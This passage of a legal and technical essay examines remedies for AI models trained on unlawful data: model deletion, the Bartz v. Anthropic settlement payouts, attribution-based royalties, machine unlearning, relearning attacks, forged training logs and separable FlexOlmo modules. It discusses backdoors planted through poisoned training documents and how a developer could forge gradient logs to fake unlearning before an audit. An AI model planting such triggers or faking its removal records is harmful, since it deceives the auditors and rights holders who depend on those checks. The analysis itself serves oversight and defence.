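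But the developer would face the same £300 million loss if it had gained only £100 from the data. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty can reasonably be a multiple of the harm when many offenders escape. He objects that the loss from deletion isn't a multiple of anything connected with the wrong, so it may discourage people from building useful models at all.

The rule could also discourage record-keeping. The FTC can easily find the unlawful fraction if a developer has a complete list of its sources, but a developer with no list may escape. This would hurt the novelist and anyone investigating planted documents, who both need those records. If the developer has published the model's weights, deleting its own copy won't affect the copies others have downloaded.

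### From unlawful data to dangerous models

The FTC had a different complaint about Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. The chain's face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as criminals, so the harm came from how the company used the system. The law professor Christina Lee argues that deletion has become two remedies that happen to work in the same way. Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss her forthcoming article on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, and Kaminski sets out the article's argument in a Jotwell review.

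Lee distinguishes a data-based remedy, which is meant to take away what a company gained from unlawful data, from a use-based remedy, which is closer to a product recall. A regulator can recall a dangerous heater without proving that the manufacturer did anything wrong, as long as there is a pattern of hazardous defects. Recalls range from warning labels and small repairs to refunds and an end to sales. The EU's AI Act already allows authorities to order the recall of an AI system.

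The distinction is useful when someone has planted documents in the training data. If tests show that a model has a dangerous backdoor, a regulator could order the developer to repair or withdraw the model without knowing which documents caused the backdoor or who wrote them. The developer would need attribution only to find who planted the documents or to remove them.

The Rite Aid order's clause on models doesn't fit this purpose well. It covers models derived from the company's photographs and videos of customers, so a system trained entirely on other people's pictures would fall outside it, even if it misidentified many customers. The order also required Rite Aid to tell anyone who had received the data to delete models trained on it, which could include models that had never harmed anybody.

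Lee's main criticism is that deletion often misses the wrongdoer and harms other people. A broker might collect data unlawfully and sell it to a developer, whose model then becomes part of software in hundreds of hospitals. Deleting the model would hurt the developer and the hospitals, but the broker would keep its money. Lee accepts that deletion may be justified if the offence is very serious or the model could do great harm, but thinks it usually isn't.

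### The Bartz settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* began when three authors accused Anthropic of downloading books from pirate libraries. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup had earlier ruled that companies may train models on books they have bought legally, but not on illegal copies. The parties settled before trial.

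The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2026) confirms a fund of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 per work before costs and lawyers' fees. The money goes to the copyright owners, and authors and publishers split the payment for a book.

According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments would cover about 70% of each award and go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that they started that week at $2,203.56 a work. Owners will get the rest after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund. That payment was originally due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. But Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450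 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's stock market listing in November made it due within 30 days.

The amount for each work is

(fund − fees and expenses) / number of works with valid claims

If $1.4 billion were left after fees and expenses, the payment would be $2,902 per work with all 482,460 works claimed. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490, which would raise it to $3,178. An author's payment therefore depends on how many works other owners claim, not on what her book contains. This is proportionate sharing with each work counted as one unit, so a short pamphlet gets as much as a long novel.

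The Bartz settlement's payment also does not depend on how much of a book a model memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that a Meta model had memorised far more of the first Harry Potter book than of *Sandman Slim*. Even if the same were true of an Anthropic model, the settlement would have paid the same amount for each book.

The settlement doesn't establish that the books were in Anthropic's products. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi, was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The payment is better described as the price of settling claims over copying than as a price for text used to train Claude, which is how Faisal describes it. For a contributor, it is evidence only that Anthropic downloaded the book.

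The US District Court for the Northern District of California assessed the settlement amount by comparing it with statutory damages, which a court can award for each infringed work without proof of what the owner lost. The usual minimum is $750 per work, a quarter of the settlement figure, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000. The court also considered that the authors might lose at trial or face years of appeals. It did not need to estimate what any book had added to a model to weigh either factor.

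A flat sum was more practical in a case this large because the administrator needed only a list of works and their owners. Paying according to each work's influence on the model would have meant arguing about the method and the score for nearly half a million works, and the experts might have cost more than many of the payments.

To be listed, a book needed a standard identification number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. If all twelve of the novelist's books qualified, she would get about $36,000, before fees and her publishers' share. If she had never registered them in the United States, she would get nothing from the fund, even if Anthropic had downloaded every one. But she would keep her right to sue, because the settlement affects only the listed works.

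Authors whose works were listed gave up claims over past copying for training, but not over what the models produce. They could still sue if a model reproduced their work, and would need the kind of evidence GEMA had in Munich.

Besides money, some authors wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete its models or name the sources of its outputs. The court rejected these requests because they went beyond the settlement, which requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The court did not decide whether a judge could order the models deleted after a trial.

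### Paying for each output

As an alternative to deletion, Wilf-Townsend suggests that a court could make a developer pay a licence fee whenever an output is similar enough to the claimant's work. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent such outputs, and the court wouldn't have to tell it how. But someone would have to decide how much similarity triggers the fee. If 90% of the words match, it may matter a great deal which 10% differ. Because the fee would depend on resemblance, a writer whose work had improved the model's plots without appearing in its sentences would earn nothing.

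Attribution scores seem to offer a way to pay that writer. The obvious formula for dividing a royalty R is

contributor's payment = R × contributor's score / sum of all scores

Dividing by the total can fail with influence scores, because they add up to zero at the best weights. The licence also needs a rule for negative scores, and the choice of rule changes who gets paid. In the earlier example, the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10 produced an output of 5.

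| Number supplied | Influence score | Share if only positive scores count | Share if the sign is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.75 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 100% | 50% |

A developer who ignores the sign of the scores pays the person who supplied the 2 for pulling the output down. A developer who counts only positive scores pays one contributor for an output that all four helped to determine. The model doesn't determine either division, but contributors and a developer could agree on one in a contract, as business partners can agree to split profits equally without measuring who did more work.

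If a licence promises to pay people for their actual influence, somebody should test whether its scores predict the results of retraining. A collecting society can do this more easily than a novelist in a lawsuit, because it can make access to the data and code a condition of the licence. It could have the developer train a small music model several times, with and without randomly chosen catalogues of songs, and compare the changes in output with the royalties each catalogue would have earned.

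The test should include catalogues that resemble the outputs but had no effect on them. In the Copenhagen experiments, sentences about "himself" often scored highly even for answers that didn't depend on them. Random errors in a royalty might average out over millions of outputs, but a consistent preference for songs that merely sound alike would not. It would also reward anyone who uploaded imitations of popular songs, at the expense of the musicians they imitated.

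## Removing one contributor's data: unlearning and separable models

Some contributors would rather have their data removed from a model than be paid for it. Unlearning is the attempt to do this without deleting the whole model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard, under which training on a record and then unlearning it should lead to the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as never training on it.

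Unlearning therefore depends on the same comparison as attribution, but it tries to produce the model that would have been trained without the contributor's data, not just estimate how that model would differ. In the toy example, where Anna's 2 and Ben's 4 give a weight of 3, unlearning Anna's number should change the weight to 4.

### Retraining a twentieth of the data

Retraining without the record, which researchers call exact unlearning, is the certain way to meet the standard. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this requires with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into equal shards, trains a separate model on each with no exchange between models, and combines their answers by vote. A record can affect only the model for its own shard, so with 20 shards, removing one record means retraining one model on 5% of the data.

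The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training data one at a time, and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy trained without the record.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining at handling eight removal requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast at handling 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. The speedup shrinks as requests affect more shards. If the novelist's twelve books were assigned to 20 shards at random, they would fall in about nine of them. A developer who expects a request to remove the books can put all twelve in one shard.

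Splitting the data into shards lowers accuracy because each model learns from much less data. The loss was under two percentage points on the purchases and house numbers, but 19.45 points on ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Starting each model from one already trained on other data cut the loss on hard tasks to about two points. But the data used to train that shared starting model isn't in the shards, so removing a contributor's data from it still requires full retraining. A language model developer would face the same limit if it pretrained one model as usual and used shards only for fine-tuning.

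Sharding could also help to settle causation, since measuring a record's effect on the vote requires retraining only one small model. It might even stop some attacks, though Bourtoule and colleagues did not test this. If 250 planted documents were scattered at random over 20 shards, each model would train on about 12, far fewer than Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. If all 250 fell in one shard, the other 19 models could outvote the one trained on them.

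### Changing the finished weights

Approximate unlearning changes the trained weights directly, which takes far less computation than retraining. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes amnesiac machine learning, in which the developer logs the change that each record makes to the weights and later subtracts it. The subtraction ignores how that change affected later training steps. Anna's example took w from 0 to 0.4 and Ben's then took it to 1.12, so subtracting Anna's 0.4 would leave 0.72, whereas training on Ben's example alone gives 0.8.

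Most methods for language models instead train the finished model a little more. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) summarises the main ones. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the data to be removed. If w starts at 3 and each step is a tenth of the gradient, four steps away from Anna's 2 take w to 4.07, just past the correct answer of 4. But further steps keep moving w away, each by more than the last, and a language model treated like this eventually stops working.

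A method called GradDiff tries to prevent this by also lowering the loss on the data that should stay. In the toy example, the developer would minimise

λ(w − 4)² − (w − 2)²

where λ is how heavily Ben's number counts. If λ is 1, the weight never settles. If λ is 3 it settles at 5, and if λ is 11 it settles at 4.2. The developer has to choose λ without knowing that the right answer is 4, because finding that out would require the retraining that the method is meant to avoid.

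Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an answer the model should disfavour, and changes the model less as that text becomes less likely. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know". RMU pushes the model's internal states, the numbers it calculates between input and output, towards a random target when the input concerns the unwanted subject. All these methods change the weights to alter how the model responds to certain inputs, but they don't necessarily produce the weights it would have had without the data.

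### Testing what is gone

The standard tests of unlearning, TOFU and MUSE, date from 2024. TOFU uses invented biographies, so a model can learn the facts in them only from the test's own data. Researchers fine-tune a model on the biographies, apply an unlearning method to remove some of them, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. MUSE uses news articles and books, and checks for memorised text, signs that the removed data was in the training set, and damage to the model's other abilities.

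Both tests mainly examine outputs, which can be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore run the original model on a question and, partway through, replace its internal state with another model's. If the replacement comes from a model retrained without the data, the original becomes less likely to give the right answer. If the original still answers correctly with the unlearned model's state, the unlearned model still contained the information.

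Each layer's score is the effect of the unlearned model's state divided by the effect of the retrained model's state. If the retrained model's state lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability by 2, and the unlearned model's state lowers it by only 0.5, the method has removed a quarter of what retraining would have removed at that layer. The full score averages the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers that held more of the information.

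The researchers compared this score with 19 others, using 30 models trained on the data and 30 trained without it. In a random pair with one model of each kind, their score ranked the two correctly 97% of the time. The figure was 72% for ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. But their score requires a retrained model for comparison. This is easy to make for a small model fine-tuned on invented biographies, but far too expensive for a novelist who wants to know whether the effect of her books has been removed from a commercial model pretrained on them.

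Unlearning can also damage knowledge that ought to stay. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested twelve methods on four models, using TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, which covers hazardous biology and hacking knowledge. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. On WMDP with an eight-billion-parameter model, one method, RMU, made perplexity about 10,000 times higher on the hazardous text and about 100 times higher on harmless text from the same fields, but left it unchanged on general text. Three of the other methods hardly changed the model's predictions even on the hazardous text.

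For a novelist's books, that harmless text would be other people's novels in the same genre. Unlearning her books with such a method might make the model worse at imitating or discussing writers who never asked to be removed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a related fault, in which words from the removed data start to act like a backdoor trigger and worsen answers to harmless questions that contain them.

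### When the knowledge comes back

Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, which can by itself undo unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual explanation that unlearning changes the weights by less than the rounding does. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, note that compression tends to harm the forgetting more than the model's usefulness. They propose a method whose unlearning better survives compression on the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks.

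More training can also bring the knowledge back. In tests on TOFU, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly recovered the knowledge when fine-tuned on the removed data. The paper's own method resisted this better, but not as well as retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a 2026 study in which a single step of fine-tuning recovered forgotten knowledge.

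Methods that score better before the attack can still be vulnerable to it. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.970 out of 1, as judged by a language model, for removing 1% of TOFU's data while keeping the rest. Seven other methods scored between 0.220 and 0.828. After one more pass through the removed data, both BLADE and the runner-up, PDU, got worse.

If the knowledge returns in such a test, the cause is unclear, because the attacker has just taught the model the removed facts again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore gives the same extra training to a model that never saw the data. Suppose the unlearned model's accuracy rises from 10% to 70%, and the other model's rises from 10% to 40%. Ordinary learning explains 30 points of the unlearned model's rise, and only the other 30 suggest that it kept some of the removed knowledge.

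Another control is to fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports accuracy on such held-out facts and compares methods at equal levels of forgetting. Without equal forgetting, the size of the recovery can mislead. If one method cuts accuracy to 45% and fine-tuning raises it to 55%, the recovery is only 10 points, but the final accuracy is higher than with a method that cuts accuracy to 30% before fine-tuning raises it to 50%.

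How often removed knowledge returns depends on the method, the model and how hard the attacker tries, so the results don't support a single figure. But the evidence is strong enough that a developer who claims to have removed a contributor's data by one of these methods should have to show more than a few prompts that failed to recover it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that, under the most comprehensive attack on them, methods tested with WMDP were no more robust than ordinary safety training, which mostly hides knowledge.

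### What a removal proves about origin

If a developer unlearns the novelist's books and the model stops describing her plots, this does not show that the model had learned the plots from her books. Training the model to say "I don't know" would stop it from describing them even if it had learned them all from reviews. The same training would work for a book that was never in the training set.

If the model still describes her plots afterwards, the developer may have failed to remove what the model learned from her books, or the model may also have learned the plots elsewhere. In the Copenhagen experiments, a model trained without the sentences that stated certain facts still got most of those facts right. Failed removal could not explain this, because the model had never seen those sentences.

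Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from "unlearning" in their narrower sense, which removes a whole subject or behaviour. Untraining the novelist's books should leave whatever the model learned from reviews. A developer who removes the plots altogether also removes what the model learned about them from sources other than her books, and the result is even weaker evidence of where the model got the plots.

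To test for planted documents, an investigator might unlearn a suspicious group and see whether the backdoor disappears, as Shan and colleagues did with images. But a crude method could stop the model responding to the trigger even if the unlearned documents were innocent and only contained the trigger phrase. The investigator should also unlearn a similar group of innocent documents and check that the backdoor survives. *MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning removed the effects of poisoned images varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the developer knew exactly which images were poisoned.

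Developers often don't know which records are poisoned. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to look for them first, but any search may miss some. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even full retraining fails in that case, because the remaining poison creates the backdoor again. If someone planted 350 documents and the developer found and removed 100, the other 250 could be enough to recreate the backdoor, so its survival would not show that the 100 were harmless.

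A developer may also offer unlearning as an answer to a legal claim. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this fails even if the unlearned model is indistinguishable from one that never had the data. In their view, the infringement is complete when the developer makes the copy, much as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them. They assume that unauthorised training infringes copyright, a premise the judge in *Bartz* rejected for legally bought books. Their argument is stronger for the copying of pirated files, because nothing done to the model afterwards changes how the developer got them.

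Unlearning can still weaken the claimant's evidence. If the developer changes the model after receiving a complaint, the novelist can no longer test the version she complained about. A court should order the developer to keep a copy of the original weights and the training data.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a record was in the training set, because training without it could have produced the same weights.

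Suppose a model has one weight, w. If a training step uses the average of Anna's 2 and Ben's 4, the gradient is 2(w − 3). A batch containing Carol's 1 and Dan's 5 gives the same gradient, whatever w is. If Anna asked the developer to remove her data, the developer could leave the model unchanged and rewrite the training log to say that Carol and Dan supplied the batch. Every step in the false log would pass a check. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

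Training a model on contributors' data has been compared to building a castle from borrowed Lego bricks. If one friend wants a brick back, the builder can return an identical brick borrowed from another friend and leave the castle intact. A builder who paints well can also make other bricks look identical.

A real network has many weights, so a substitute batch has to match many gradients at once. Thudi and colleagues showed mathematically that this gets easier with larger batches, because their averages vary less. They also tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that had used a certain image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one that produced the most similar weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the difference in weights was about one millionth. They concluded that a developer can't prove unlearning with the weights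 or even an ordinary training log. It can only prove that it followed a suitable procedure, and an auditor has to check this.

The argument is weaker when the model reproduces someone's text. One picture of a handwritten 7 can replace another, but a substitute for an unusual passage of the novel would have to teach the model the same words in the same order. Another copy of the passage would do that, and specially designed text like Bouaziz and colleagues' might, but ordinary writing would not. A developer could therefore use forging to hide whose copy of the passage it trained on, but could not easily hide that it trained on a copy.

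### Can an auditor catch a forged log?

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that forging is impossible if the match has to be exact. They proved that no other batch could produce the same weights at a given training step if certain conditions hold, and an auditor can check those conditions. The conditions held at every step they sampled, including some that the earlier method had judged forgeable. Small mismatches also grew during later training until the final models were clearly different. Baluta has suggested using the test in lawsuits over copyrighted training data.

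The two sides disagree partly about how much error an auditor should accept. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest reruns differ because of rounding. Reruns matched exactly when they used the same chip and software and the automatic tuning that varies the order of calculations was turned off. Reruns on a different chip did differ, so an auditor who accepts no error would reject some honest developers.

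Suliman and colleagues compared these honest errors with forged ones. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. In a low-precision number format called bfloat16, it was still about 100 times as large. Replacing a single example was much harder to detect, because its effect was small compared with that of the rest of the batch. When a forger replaced one example in every hundred in bfloat16, the forged error was sometimes no larger than an honest one.

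That is the harder case for the novelist. Developers of large language models use huge batches, so one passage of her novel would be a tiny part of a batch, and they often train at low precision. Nobody knows how well the check would work at that scale, since Suliman and colleagues' largest model had fewer than six million parameters.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, are more optimistic. They calculated how much of the space of possible data could serve as a forgery. If the gradients must match to within ε, the size of that region falls at least as fast as

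ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the permitted error shrinks this limit by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A random record is therefore extremely unlikely to work, and one designed for the purpose may look odd enough for an auditor to notice. But the calculation treats data as points in continuous space. Text consists of separate words, and two web pages can be nearly identical.

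Good training records would provide much of the evidence missing from the weights. They would include the starting weights, the settings, every batch in order, and copies of the model saved during training. An auditor could load a saved copy, rerun the next step on the listed batch, and compare the result with the next copy. Suppose the novelist's books were in 400 of 2.5 million batches and the developer forged all 400. Rerunning 1,000 randomly chosen batches has about a 15% chance of including at least one forged batch. Rerunning 10,000 raises the chance to 80% and takes 0.4% of the computation used in training, but the auditor needs a copy of the model saved just before each of those batches.

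The developer could also lodge a digital fingerprint of each batch with an independent body during training. This would stop it from rewriting the log after a complaint, though it could still have lied at the start. *zkUnlearner* (2025) goes further and proposes zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning, designed to resist forging. These would let a developer prove that it followed the procedure without revealing the data.

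Even a perfect log mainly proves that the novel was used in training. But with the log, the code and enough computing power, an expert could rerun the training from the first step that used the novel, leaving the novel out, to test how it affected the model in the run that produced the disputed version.

### A module for each owner

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping contributions separate from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI built a language model this way, called *FlexOlmo*. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on public data. Each data owner then takes a copy and trains a new module, called an expert, on its own data and computers. The public model's weights stay fixed, so every module learns to work alongside the same public model. The owner shares the finished module without having to share the data.

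In the combined model, a router chooses modules for each token at each layer and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. To withdraw its data, an owner has its module and the matching part of the router removed. No other owner's module was trained on that data, so nothing needs retraining.

The researchers used seven datasets to stand in for private owners' data, including news, creative writing, Reddit posts and code. With all seven modules, the model averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller experiment with modules for maths, code and educational text, they also trained comparison models on all the data together.

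| Model | Average score | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

The separable model therefore scored 3.7 points lower than the best jointly trained model, which took twice the computation, but no lower on average than the jointly trained model that took the same computation. The loss was largest on code. When the researchers removed the news module from the larger model, it got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

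This makes causation unusually easy to test. An investigator who finds a backdoor can switch off one module at a time and see whether the backdoor disappears, without any training. The Shapley value also becomes practical to compute, since seven modules have only 128 combinations, and it would still be needed because the modules' effects don't add up. On one group of multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7 and every separately trained expert scored less, but the combined model scored 70.8, an improvement that no single owner could claim.

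Removal may be incomplete if the model has been through an optional step that tunes the whole router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. An owner's data could then slightly influence parts of the router that remain after the owner withdraws. Skipping the step, or repeating it after each withdrawal, would avoid this. However, the researchers got their best results with the step, and skipping it lowered the larger model's average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

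A module can also reveal some of its data while in use. The researchers gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and tried ten times to get the rest. They recovered a close match for 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with the maths module and for 0.1% from the public model, which had not been trained on the maths data. The public model's matches apparently occurred because some openings have only one likely continuation. Roughly one in seven of FlexOlmo's matches might therefore have appeared without the module.

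FlexOlmo's modules are much like separate client accounts. If Hallett had kept Mrs Cotterill's money in a separate account, she could have identified it without any presumption about whose money he spent. The comparison works less well for the model's answers, because several modules usually contribute to each answer, as if several clients had bought something together. The router's weights don't give each module's share of the answer, because later layers transform what each module adds.

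The creative writing module contained many authors' work, so a novelist's contribution to it would again be mixed with everyone else's. She could ask for her own module, but twelve books are far too little text to train one like those in FlexOlmo, each of which learned from 50 billion tokens. A publisher or collecting society could offer a module for its whole catalogue and withdraw it when the licence ended, but it would still need a contract requiring the developer to delete its copies. If the model had already learned her plots from reviews in the public data, removing the module would not remove them.
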